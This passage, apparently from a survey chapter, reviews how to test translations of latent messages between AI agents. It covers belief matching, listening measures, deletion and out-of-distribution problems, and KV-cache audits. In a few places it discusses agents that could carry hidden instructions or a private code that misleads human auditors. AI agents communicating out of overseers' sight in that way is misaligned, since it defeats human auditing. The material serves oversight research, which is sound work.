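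Computing $q$ exactly would mean summing over every possible situation, so Andreas and colleagues approximate it. They draw pairs of observations at random, add some alternative situations the speaker might have been in, and compare the two beliefs over that short list. One network, trained to imitate the agent, estimates how likely each vector is in each situation. Another, trained on records of people, does the same for English phrases. The program then scores every phrase in a fixed inventory and picks the best. For bird photographs, the inventory was the 50 most common two-word phrases in people's descriptions. This method can't compose a new sentence, and it always returns a phrase, even if none on the list comes close. Anyone using it should therefore look at the value of $q$ as well as the winning phrase.

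### What the theorem guarantees

Choosing translations by belief could still lead to bad actions, as "many" shows. Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If $q(z, z') \le D$, a listener who gets the translation can expect a reward of at least

$$\text{reward with the original message} - \sqrt{2D}$$

The proof uses the total variation distance $\delta$, the largest gap between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least $2\delta^2$, so $\delta$ averages at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any fixed way of acting by at most $\delta$. The proof uses this replacement twice, first from the original belief to the translated one, under which the listener's chosen action is the best available, and then back. The total loss is at most $2\sqrt{D/2}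 = \sqrt{2D}$.

The guarantee is weak unless the beliefs nearly match. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 requires a $D$ of 0.005 or less. Once $D$ reaches 0.5, the bound is as large as the entire reward, so it guarantees nothing for "hexagon" and "many".

The result also depends on the strong assumptions that there is one message and one action, that the reward depends only on that action and the two observations, and that the listener always takes the best action given an accurate belief. Andreas and colleagues present it as a source of intuition about idealised games. The converse doesn't hold, because a translation that doesn't reduce the reward may still induce a very different belief, as "few" does.

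### Colours, birds and cars

The experiments used three games. In two, both players saw a pair of items, colours in one game and bird photographs in the other, and the speaker had to tell the listener which was the target. The third was the driving game, played on a small grid. To get human data for the driving game, Andreas and colleagues recorded 382 games between paid online workers, who could send messages of one to three words.

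"Translating Neuralese" tested what a listener came to believe by giving the listener a translated message and two possible situations, and asking which one the speaker had been in. Random guessing would be right half the time. A simple statistical model stood in for the human listener, and it agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% of the time on birds and driving.

They compared belief matching with random translations and with a conventional machine-translation rule, which picks the phrase people most often use in situations where the message occurs. That rule favours common phrases even when they say little. Belief matching can pick a rare phrase if it fits better. *Translating Neuralese* reports these accuracies:

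| Game and direction | Random | Machine-translation rule | Belief matching | Listener who shares the speaker's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to simulated person | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Colours, person to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Birds, agent to simulated person | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Birds, person to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Driving, agent to simulated person | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
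| Driving, person to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Belief matching scores highest in every row. On colours, the simulated person did slightly better with translated neuralese (0.86) than with real people's descriptions (0.83), which suggests that the agents found a better way to describe colours. But on driving, the translation lost most of what the vector conveyed. Another agent could identify the sender's situation 85% of the time from the raw vector, while the simulated person could do so 57% of the time from the translation.

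The behaviour test gives less information. Andreas and colleagues replayed a person's recorded moves and messages, translated the messages into neuralese, and let an agent drive the other car:

| Translation | Average reward | Share of games completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| Machine-translation rule | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Belief matching | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| None needed (two agents) | 1.93 | 0.71 |

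Random translations lowered the game completion rate by only three percentage points, so this measure could hardly distinguish a good translator from a bad one. Carton and colleagues' null difference would have been small here. The replayed person also ignored everything the agent sent, so the test covers only translation from English into neuralese. An auditor needs translation from neuralese into English, and the belief test provides the only evidence for that direction.

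### A substitution test with nothing removed

Belief matching has nearly the same form as translation sufficiency, in that both replace the message with its translation and count a small change as good. But in belief matching, $q$ measures the change in a belief about the sender rather than in the receiver's action. Belief matching gets the belief that a sentence induces from a model of how people use English, so it doesn't need an encoder to turn English back into vectors, but the score will be wrong if that model is wrong.

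Comparing beliefs can expose inventions that sufficiency misses. Take the planner that sends a robot to dock 3 and then to recharge, and the translator that adds "the crate is fragile". Suppose that one crate in ten is fragile and that the planner's messages are the same for fragile crates as for sturdy ones. A listener who gets the original message should then put the chance of a fragile crate at 10%. If the translation raises this to 99%, the divergence is about 3.8. Leaving out the recharge order shows up as well. If the original message makes a listener 99% sure that the planner wants the robot to recharge, and the translation leaves this at 10%, the divergence is about 2.2. The robot's handling of the crate doesn't enter into either figure. (The percentages are invented.)

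However, the experimenter has to list fragility among the things that might vary. Andreas and colleagues used games in which the possible situations and their probabilities were known. Nobody has such a list for LLM agents working on open-ended tasks. An experimenter could still test one suspicious clause at a time by running the planner on fragile and sturdy crates and checking whether its messages differ.

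Belief matching has no counterpart to comprehensiveness. It never removes part of the message, so the score can't measure whether the receiver relied on the part the translator described. The formula also leaves out the actual receiver. Its "listener" is an ideal reasoner who knows how the sender tends to use messages, so $q$ would be the same if the real receiver ignored every message.

### Messages that nobody uses

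That can happen with trained agents. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had two agents play games in which the payoffs changed every round. Each agent saw both players' payoffs, exchanged a symbol with the other and then chose a move. The agents seemed to communicate, and one of them clearly learned to signal its next move. In the smallest games, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next move, a standard measure, was 0.202, compared with about 0.001 for random messages.

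Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents, replacing their messages with random symbols before delivery. The measure was 0.198, although no agent ever received what the other had sent. This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its move and its message, and those layers learned to group situations by the move the agent was about to make. Even an untrained output layer on top of them produced messages that indicated the move. When separate networks chose the move and the message, the measure fell to 0.028.

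These agents showed positive signaling (messages that reveal something about the sender) but almost no positive listening (receivers that respond to them). The messages were also redundant, because a separate network could predict an agent's move almost as well from the payoffs alone.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication (CIC). The experimenter freezes a game just before the receiver acts, delivers each possible message in turn, and records the probability of each move. The calculation for one game is then

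$$\mathrm{CIC} = \sum_{m} \sum_{a} p(a, m) \log \frac{p(a, m)}{p(a)\, p(m)}, \qquad p(a, m) = p(a \mid o, m)\, p(m)$$

where $m$ is a message, $a$ is a move and $o$ is what the receiver observes. The final figure is the average over many games. In the smallest games, changing the message made practically no difference 89.3% of the time. In the largest, the share was 99.9%.

Calculating the measure separately for each game matters. Suppose the sender always announces its move truthfully and the receiver always picks the best reply. The best reply to a given move depends on the payoffs, so across many random games the receiver's moves show no correlation with the messages. A measure that pools the games would detect no listening, even though the receiver depends on every message.

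Trying every message is easy with four symbols but impossible when a message is a long text or a KV cache. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling messages from the sender instead, and Zhang and Emu have since adapted the signaling and listening measures to latent messages. Lowe and colleagues also warn against setting messages to zero, because a network may fail on such an unfamiliar input even if the messages never contained anything useful.

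Language models listen only some of the time. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) had LLM agents exchange numbers while playing strategic games, and tested whether their decisions varied with the numbers they received. Decisions varied in 28 of 117 testable combinations of conditions when another agent had chosen the numbers. When the numbers were random, decisions varied in 3 of 53, which is the rate expected by chance. Because these results are associations, they are weaker evidence than a CIC score, but they suggest that a translator shouldn't assume the receiving agent is listening.

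Whether a translation test should track signaling or listening depends on what the translation is for. Explaining why a receiver acted requires evidence of listening, because even a perfect translation doesn't explain the action if the receiver would have done the same thing after a different message. Finding hidden instructions or checking a sender's honesty requires evidence of signaling, and even accidental signals can be useful for that. Translating the symbols in Lowe and colleagues' games as "I will play the first move" would help an auditor predict what the sender will do, but would be misleading as an account of how the two agents coordinated.

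Some communication doesn't depend on what messages contain. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe agents that passed on information through the number of turns they took before ending a game. A translator that worked message by message would miss this information.

### Coordination without shared meaning

Even when the receiver listens and the task always succeeds, the agents may not agree on what their signals mean. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) simulated two simple agents that took turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or green state and sent a signal, and the receiver then opened or closed a switch. Each agent could see only its own environment. Both got the same reward, and neither knew in advance which action suited which colour.

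After 10,000 rounds, pairs earned the maximum reward. Yet only 49% of the receiver's actions were the ones the sender would have taken on getting the same signal. The actions always matched in about 40% of the simulations and never matched in another 40%.

The agents can succeed this way because each direction of communication can have its own code. Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. Agent 1 sends "A" for red, and agent 2 opens the switch when it receives "A". But agent 2 sends "A" for green, and agent 1 closes the switch when it receives "A". Every round succeeds, although each agent uses "A" in the opposite way from its partner.

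This breaks the assumption in *Translating Neuralese* that both players follow the same policy. If a translator pooled the two agents' messages, "A" would appear with red and green equally often, and the belief it induced would be no better than a guess. Using a separate dictionary for each sender fixes that, because "A" from agent 1 means that the state is red. A translation of "A" as an order, such as "open the switch", is harder to judge. It correctly predicts what agent 2 will do and would get an excellent sufficiency score, but agent 1 treats "A" as a reason to close the switch. No test based on this pair's success would reveal that difference.

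When Kondylidis and colleagues added a third agent, it exposed the misunderstanding. The average reward recovered to only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds, and the failures came from pairs that had misunderstood each other. Groups of three that all interacted from the start reached 98% agreement on intent and coped well when a fourth agent joined, but three agents weren't enough if two of them never interacted with each other. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a similar finding by other researchers, in which adding a third agent to a pair with different codes was enough to produce a shared code. These simulations are tiny, but they suggest testing a translation with a receiver that didn't learn alongside the sender.

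In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) consider translating private codes unreliable and propose testing the agents' vocabulary instead. For example, if one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases", the experimenter shows both agents the same cases and asks each whether "high-risk" applies. The term passes if, allowing for sampling error, the agents contradict each other less often than a set limit (5% in the simulations). Agents then use only terms that pass for important decisions. This cut disagreement by 51% in a content-moderation task with fine-tuned language models.

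The same procedure could test whether an agent and a person apply a translated term to the same cases. It depends on the agents answering as they would in real use, and it can leave them with very few terms to use. When simulated agents had randomly different meanings, 95 of 100 runs ended with no approved terms.

### Translations scored against captions

The more recent translation work by Levy and colleagues doesn't consult a listener. Their system learned from unpaired collections of agent messages and English captions. They compared each translation with five human captions of the same picture and kept the best score. Their measures included BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word.

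Across four versions of the game, BLEU scores ranged from 6.1 to 9.2 (out of 100) and METEOR scores from 0.28 to 0.31 (out of 1). Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07 on BLEU and 0.12 on METEOR, which is good evidence that the trained agents' messages and their translations have something in common. The same system scored only 5.7 on BLEU when it translated Chinese captions into English, so the low scores partly reflect how hard it is to translate without paired examples.

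But the BLEU scores don't match how well the receivers understood the messages. Receivers did worst when all ten pictures showed the same kind of object, yet the translations from that game had the second-highest BLEU score. Translations from the game with unrelated pictures scored lower, although receivers did best in that game, with 80.2% correct.

Captions may also be the wrong reference. Levy and colleagues suspect that agents faced with ten similar pictures signal low-level features such as camera angle, background and the size of objects. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a more extreme case, in which agents that had learned to communicate about photographs of some 500 kinds of object did nearly as well with pictures of random noise. Their signals can't have meant "dog" or "car", and the agents were probably comparing some simple visual property of the two images. Judging translations of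 such a code against captions could favor a wrong one, such as "a dog on a sofa", over a faithful one, such as "brighter on the left".

Caption scores are also poor at detecting invented content. One translation from Levy and colleagues ends with "and a mouse", though the picture contains no mouse. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the system padding its output to the usual length of a caption. An invented phrase like this lowers BLEU a little, just as an unusual but correct phrase would.

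Levy and colleagues propose a better test for future work, in which the system translates a message into English and then back into the agents' code, and the receiver judges how much of the original survived. Their system already translates in both directions, so it could do the re-encoding step that is so difficult for latent messages. But if the two directions had come to share a private code, the receiver could recover the whole message from English that misleads a human reader.

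## Hase and colleagues on deletion: inputs the model was never trained on

A re-encoded translation may be unlike any message the receiver was trained on. Tests that delete words have the same problem. A film review with half its words missing doesn't resemble the reviews a classifier was trained on, so the classifier's response to it may reveal little about how it handles ordinary reviews. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution.

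### Lost information or a strange input

The best-known version of this complaint is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). If a classifier's accuracy falls when an experimenter blanks the supposedly important parts of an image, those parts may have been informative, or accuracy may have fallen because the classifier was never trained on images with blanked parts.

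Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, they replaced the pixels it ranked highest with the average colour in both the training and test images. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on images with pixels removed, a fall in accuracy should reflect missing information.

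An ordinary classifier got 76.68% of photographs right on the ImageNet dataset. After Hooker and colleagues blanked a random 90% of the pixels, it got 0.5% right. Retraining on photographs with 90% of their pixels missing raised this to 63.53%. The remaining pixels were therefore enough for most of the answers, and most of the original drop came from testing the classifier on images unlike those it was trained on.

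They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which were relevant to the answer, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

One drawback of ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained model isn't the one that produced the explanations. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. ROAR also scores an explanation method over a whole dataset, so it can't assess the explanation of a single prediction. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a 2023 critique, reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

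### A score that depends on the random seed

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but think Hooker and colleagues gave the wrong reason. They argue that if a trained model's confidence drops when an experimenter replaces some features, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the drop. The model might have responded differently if it had been trained on such inputs, but then it would have been a different model.

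Their own objection is that the score doesn't mean what people take it to mean. They call this "social misalignment", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People who hear that a word was important to a prediction expect that the model learned from its training data to treat the word as evidence. But the model's response to inputs it was never trained on depends heavily on its prior (the tendencies it has before training) and on the random seed that sets its starting weights.

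Hase and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose someone trains BERT, an early language model, to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. The experimenter then measures a word's importance by replacing it with MASK, a placeholder token. If $f$ is the classifier's confidence in the label it originally predicted, the importance of a word is

$$f(\text{word}) - f(\text{MASK})$$

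MASK never appears in the dictionary, so the classifier has learned no sentiment for it, and the second term depends largely on the random seed. In a made-up example, two classifiers trained with different seeds both give "dreadful" a 95% probability of being negative. If one gives MASK a 90% probability of being negative, the importance of "dreadful" is 0.05. If the other gives MASK only 20%, the importance is 0.75, even though both learned the same thing about "dreadful".

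This version of the argument suits an audit of agents better than the original, because the auditor is examining one particular receiver. If a robot stops when its message is blank, the blank caused the stop, but this doesn't show that the robot had learned to rely on what the message said.

### Five ways to remove a word

Some ways of removing words produce stranger inputs than others. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and the related model RoBERTa, using a different random seed for each copy, on film reviews and on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways:

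| Method | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, with a setting that stops the classifier from attending to the removed tokens |
| MASK token | A placeholder for each removed token |
| Slice out | A shorter text without the removed tokens |
| Zero vector | A string of zeros for each removed token |
| Marginalise | Plausible substitutes from another language model, with predictions averaged over several versions |

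Every method removed the same tokens, so a larger drop in accuracy suggested that the input was less like the training data. Accuracy dropped least with attention masking and the MASK token. Zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the MASK token did. Slicing tokens out, which is how DeYoung and colleagues delete words in ERASER, lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than attention masking did.

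Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method, which is odd, since it's the only one of the five that fills the gaps with plausible words. But accuracy may be a poor measure of how familiar the inputs are to the classifier. If most of a review is missing, another model could easily replace criticism with praise, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer. Realistic replacements can introduce new evidence, so anyone who uses them on agent messages has to control what they convey.

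### Training on damaged text

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on damaged inputs. In what they call counterfactual training, each batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Unlike ROAR, this produces a single model that does the task and lets experimenters test individual predictions. The training lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) later fine-tuned RoBERTa on masked text in a similar way and found no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets.

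The explanations scored worse after counterfactual training, often by a wide margin. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the best explanations found by random search scored 55.78 points for comprehensiveness with the standard model and 31.62 with the counterfactually trained one. On the sentence task, sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.54 to 15.38. Hase and colleagues think the standard model makes good scores too easy to get, because its confidence on a strange input is easily pushed to one extreme or the other. They warn against preferring the standard model on the grounds that it seems easier to explain.

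Hase and colleagues also compared methods of finding explanations, typically allowing each one 1,000 passes through the model. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. LIME, which did well on comprehensiveness in ERASER's film reviews, scored worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Only Parallel Local Search, which they designed, consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random sets, swaps words in and out, and keeps a change only if the score improves. It beat random search by up to 7.6 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness.

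If blind search can find explanations that score well, a translator that tries many wordings and keeps the best-scoring one can probably raise its score without producing a more faithful translation. Any comparison should therefore give a random baseline as many attempts as the translator had.

### The problem in current language models

BERT and RoBERTa learned by filling in masked words, so they had at least met the MASK token before anyone trained them to classify. Most current language models learn by predicting the next token and may never have seen a placeholder. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. One was an off-the-shelf version that follows instructions, and the other had extra training on the test tasks. They counted an altered film review as out-of-distribution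 if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original reviews. The ranges below cover three methods of choosing which tokens to alter:

| Alteration | Out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned model | Out-of-distribution for the off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing tokens | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| "Unknown word" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| MASK token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
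| Attention mask | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Rewriting by an editor model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Attention masking was one of the two best methods for BERT, but it produced mostly unfamiliar inputs for the off-the-shelf Gemma. Fine-tuning Gemma on the tasks apparently made it far more tolerant of masking, although a model can give an arbitrary answer even to a fairly probable text. An agent built on a general-purpose model is probably more like the off-the-shelf version, at least when its messages are text.

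The editor in the last row is a separate language model that rewrites the chosen tokens to try to change Gemma's prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh consider an explanation more faithful if the editor can change the prediction by rewriting fewer of the explanation's highest-ranked tokens. The rankings of explanation methods stayed consistent across three editors but changed considerably with the other kinds of alteration.

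The choice of alteration also affects results for somewhat larger models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared deletion with "retrieval infill", which replaces the unselected words with words from other examples. In their illustration, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", while infill produces something like "gorgeous a seductive an". They then count how often the selected words preserve the prediction better than random sets of the same size. With $M$ random sets, the chance of doing this well by luck is

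$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{M + 1}$$

In the illustration, the explanation beats 46 of 50 random sets (92%) after deletion, but only 68% after infill. Even the deletion result gives $p = 5/51$, or about 0.10, so a single example is weak evidence.

With 500 examples per dataset, deletion and infill sometimes gave very different win rates. Attention weights for a Llama 3.2 model on the sentence task had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, which is worse than chance. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching methods moved the explanation across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. For long film reviews, infill usually gave the higher win rate. The two methods agreed almost exactly for a Qwen model on the sentence task, at about 77%, and such agreement is better evidence than either result alone. However,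 infilled text is hardly natural English, and Basu and Chakraborty accept that any intervention creates inputs the model wasn't trained on.

They also scored reasoning steps written by ten larger commercial models. ERASER's raw scores and their own win rates led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only ERASER's verdict was positive. Removing almost anything damaged the output, so removing random steps often produced equally high scores.

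Deleting parts of an input sometimes pushes a model toward one particular answer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a classifier that correctly labels a brain scan "tumour" but switches to "healthy" after they blank irrelevant parts, although the tumour is still visible. They measured the same kind of skew in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions.

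Large models can also respond too little to deletion. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model may keep predicting a review's sentiment from prior knowledge after every sentiment-bearing word is gone. It may also refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural. This is a position paper with no new experiments, but both behaviours would distort a test on an agent. A robot that has learned where fragile goods usually go might ignore a damaged message, and a cautious one might stop and ask for help.

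### Applying the remedies to a receiving agent

ROAR would train a new receiver on messages with the translated content removed. If the new receiver can't find the right dock, the task requires that content. But this doesn't show whether the deployed receiver used the content, because the new one may have learned to read the messages differently. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR from their framework for comparing faithfulness metrics because it intervenes on the model itself.

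If the sender and receiver learn together during counterfactual training, the sender may learn to repeat important content because parts of its messages keep disappearing. The pair could end up with a new code that the existing translator can't read. Freezing the sender prevents this, but training still changes the receiver. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes models to cope with altered inputs, and Basu and Chakraborty object that this shows how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood such inputs. An auditor needs to know how faithful the explanation is to the model as deployed.

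The objection is much weaker if developers do this training before they deploy the agents. The deployed receiver can then handle partial messages, and the translator can learn the final code. A developer might well accept a loss of 0.7 points for agents that are easier to audit, though nobody has measured the loss for agent messages. An outside auditor who gets a finished system can't train the agents before deployment.

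Sridhar and colleagues avoid retraining by correcting the model's output. If $z$ is the list of raw scores that the model gives to $m$ possible answers, they compute

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

and choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answers on damaged inputs match the model's answers on the intact ones as closely as possible. This needs only $m^2 + m$ numbers, or 20 for a robot choosing among four docks. In their medical tests it was competitive with retraining and sometimes better. It requires access to the receiver's scores, and it would be much harder to fit for an agent that writes free text, where every token in the vocabulary is a possible answer. It also corrects a general lean toward one dock more easily than an erratic response to one particular message.

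Realistic replacements don't require changing the agent. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent substitutes for selected words so that the classifier never sees broken text. For a latent message, the sender can produce the substitute instead. The experimenter could change the planner's instructions from dock 3 to dock 1, keep everything else the same, and deliver the resulting message. If the robot goes to dock 1, it was using that part of the message. This works only if the experimenter can run the sender, and the new instruction might alter other parts of the message too. It also tests the effect of naming a different dock, whereas deletion tries to test the effect of giving no instruction. An easier option is to deliver a real message from another example. Two audits of latent messages have compared this with blanking.

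Editing the numbers directly is riskier than it looks, even if every number comes from a real message. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain this with a circle. Suppose all of a model's natural states lie within a distance $r$ of some centre. One state is at the right-hand edge and another is at the top. An experimenter who combines the horizontal position of the first with the vertical position of the second gets a point at a distance of

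$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

which is outside the circle. Pasting the dock number from one message into another could similarly create a message that no sender would produce. Grant and colleagues found that three common ways of editing internal states all moved them away from their natural distribution.

### When a correct translation fails

An encoder that confuses dock numbers can make a correct translation look wrong, as in the earlier warehouse example. An unfamiliar format can do the same even if the encoder gets the dock right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the re-encoded order lacks the traces of planning that real messages contain. The robot wasn't trained on messages like this and usually goes to dock 1 when it receives one, so the probability of dock 3 falls from 0.92 to 0.30, a sufficiency drop of 0.62. If the robot tended to go to dock 3 instead, almost any translation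 would pass. The null difference from Carton and colleagues wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem, because a robot may respond differently to a strange message than to no message.

An experimenter can check how unusual the re-encoded messages are. Grant and colleagues measured the distance between edited and natural states and compared it with the distance between natural states and one another. The same comparison would work for messages, but a large distance isn't always a problem. If the next layer multiplies a state $h$ by weights $W$, then adding any $v$ for which $Wv = 0$ makes no difference, because

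$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

Other differences can activate pathways that natural inputs never use. The receiver may then act as the experimenter expected, but for an unrelated reason, or it may change behaviour that the experimenter isn't watching. A re-encoded translation may therefore produce the right action by accident.

For a more direct check, the experimenter could adapt Basu and Chakraborty's random baselines by putting 50 wrong translations of similar length through the same encoder and counting how often the correct one preserves the robot's choice better. All 51 re-encoded messages would be about equally unfamiliar to the robot, so the format should affect them similarly. In the example above, if orders for other docks give dock 3 a probability of only 0.05, the correct translation does better every time despite its drop of 0.62. The wrong translations have to name other docks,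 because with four equally common docks, about a quarter of randomly chosen translations would name dock 3. If the robot ignores every re-encoded message, all 51 translations tie, and the experimenter learns that the encoder is unusable but nothing about the translation.

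## Two audits of latent messages: replacing a message instead of deleting it

Replacing a latent message with a real one from another example avoids most of the problems of blanking it, because the receiver gets the usual format with the wrong content. Two audits from July and August 2026 used such mismatched messages on agents that pass one another KV caches. Neither audit translated messages, but they show how much of the effect of removing part of a message can come from the removal itself rather than from the lost content. The comprehensiveness of a translation depends on that effect.

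### A question only the sender can answer

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) mainly tested the cache-passing system LatentMAS. Zou and colleagues, who built LatentMAS, prove that an agent produces the same output from the cache it receives as it would from processing the earlier agents' outputs directly. The information is therefore available to the receiver, but the receiver doesn't necessarily use it.

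Cheng and colleagues made the receiver depend on the message by inventing facts that only the sender could see. For each example, they generated a registry of four lines, each pairing a name with a "signal word", such as *invyqqz* with *zevrlel*. Both were random seven-letter strings, so no model could have learned the pairs in training. The receiver saw one signal word and had to say which of four names, labelled A to D, it belonged to, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

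They then asked the same questions under several conditions, or arms. Each arm had 500 questions and three runs. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Arm | What the receiver gets | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | The cache for this example | 500, 500, 500 |
| No private facts | The cache of a sender that read a registry in the same format, but one that can't answer the question | 126, 122, 117 |
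| Mismatched | The cache for a different example | 53, 60, 53 |
| Zeroed | A cache of the same size filled with zeros | 8, 11, 8 |
| Plain text | The registry itself, written in the receiver's prompt | 500, 500, 500 |

On ordinary benchmarks they also used a cache of random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real one.

### What zeroing adds to the score

Write $T$, $I$ and $Z$ for the receiver's accuracy with the true message, with no private facts, and with zeros. Then

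$$T - Z = (T - I) + (I - Z)$$

The first term on the right is the value of the private facts. The second is the difference between getting a normal message without those facts and getting zeros. With the averages from the table, in percentage points, this is

$$98.2 = 75.7 + 22.5$$

An experimenter who only zeroed the message would attribute 98.2 points to its content, overstating the value of the facts by about 22 points.

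The equation is only arithmetic, and its interpretation depends on whether the message without private facts is a fair baseline. It seems to be, because the receiver scored about 24% with that message, close to the guessing rate. When zeros replaced the message, the receiver scored under 2%, so it can't simply have been guessing.

The problem with zeroing the cache may be that it often stops the receiver from giving a readable answer. In a second version of the task, with the registry written as a short paragraph of prose, about three-quarters of the receiver's outputs with a zeroed cache ran on until they hit the length limit, and only about a quarter contained a readable answer. Cheng and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong.

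The prose version also shows that the better baseline can fail. The true message still scored 500 every time, but the message without private facts scored only 22, 31 and 20, much like the zeroed one. It too disrupted the answer format, in about 80% of cases. Subtracting its score from the true message's score credits the facts with 95 percentage points, but they would get only 75 if the comparison were with a receiver that guessed. Anyone using these arms should therefore report how many outputs contained a usable answer, as well as how many were correct.

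The registry result isn't peculiar to one model. Across five models from three families, the private facts were worth between 61 and 77 points.

### Wrong content can be worse than none

With a mismatched message, the receiver scored about 11%, well below chance. In 64.2% to 64.8% of cases, it gave the letter that was correct for the example the message came from. With no private facts, it gave that letter only 20.8% to 23.4% of the time. The receiver was evidently using the message and being misled by it. The accuracy gap between true and mismatched messages is 88.9 points, 13 points more than the gain from having the private facts.

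Replacing a message can do much more harm than sending it did good. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, two agents each held one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver answered 72.6% of questions correctly with no message, 80.8% with the correct message and 46.8% with a message from another question. Replacing the correct message therefore lowered accuracy by 34 points, although sending it had raised accuracy by only 8.2.

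Some receivers tolerate mismatched messages better. On familiar household tasks, Interlat's 7-billion-parameter receiver succeeded 61.4% of the time with a message from another task, about the same as with no message. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) penalized harm from mismatched messages when training a link between two models. On a general-knowledge test, its receiver scored 78.04% with the right message, 36.40% with the wrong one and 37.45% with none. Both systems were trained with mismatched messages, so other receivers may not be as tolerant.

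The effect of replacing messages with random numbers is even less predictable. Du and colleagues replaced Interlat's messages with random vectors that had the same covariance as the real ones but a mean of zero. The 7-billion-parameter receiver scored 60.0% with these vectors, nearly as high as with no message. A 0.5-billion-parameter receiver fell from 50.5% to 13.8%.

A mismatched message can show that the receiver responds to content. To measure how much a particular fact contributes, an experimenter needs a message that lacks that fact but is otherwise as similar as possible to the original.

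### When the receiver could manage alone

On ordinary benchmarks the receiver sees the whole question, so there are no private facts to withhold. Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Qwen3-8B's average scores on MedQA were:

| What the receiver gets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The true message | 75.20% |
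| A mismatched message | 74.80% |
| No message | 64.20% |
| A zeroed message | 60.52% |

Replacing the message with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with a message about a different patient lowered it by 0.4. Of the 14.7 points, 10.6 came from losing the benefit of having any real message, and 3.7 came from harm done by the zeros themselves. Part of the 10.6-point benefit came from the receiver keeping to the answer format rather than from medical reasoning, since 554 of 2,500 answers were unreadable without a message, compared with 34 with the true message.

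An auditor who relied on zeroing could easily conclude that the sender had supplied a diagnosis. A translator might then render the message as a diagnosis that, even if accurate, explained almost none of the improvement.

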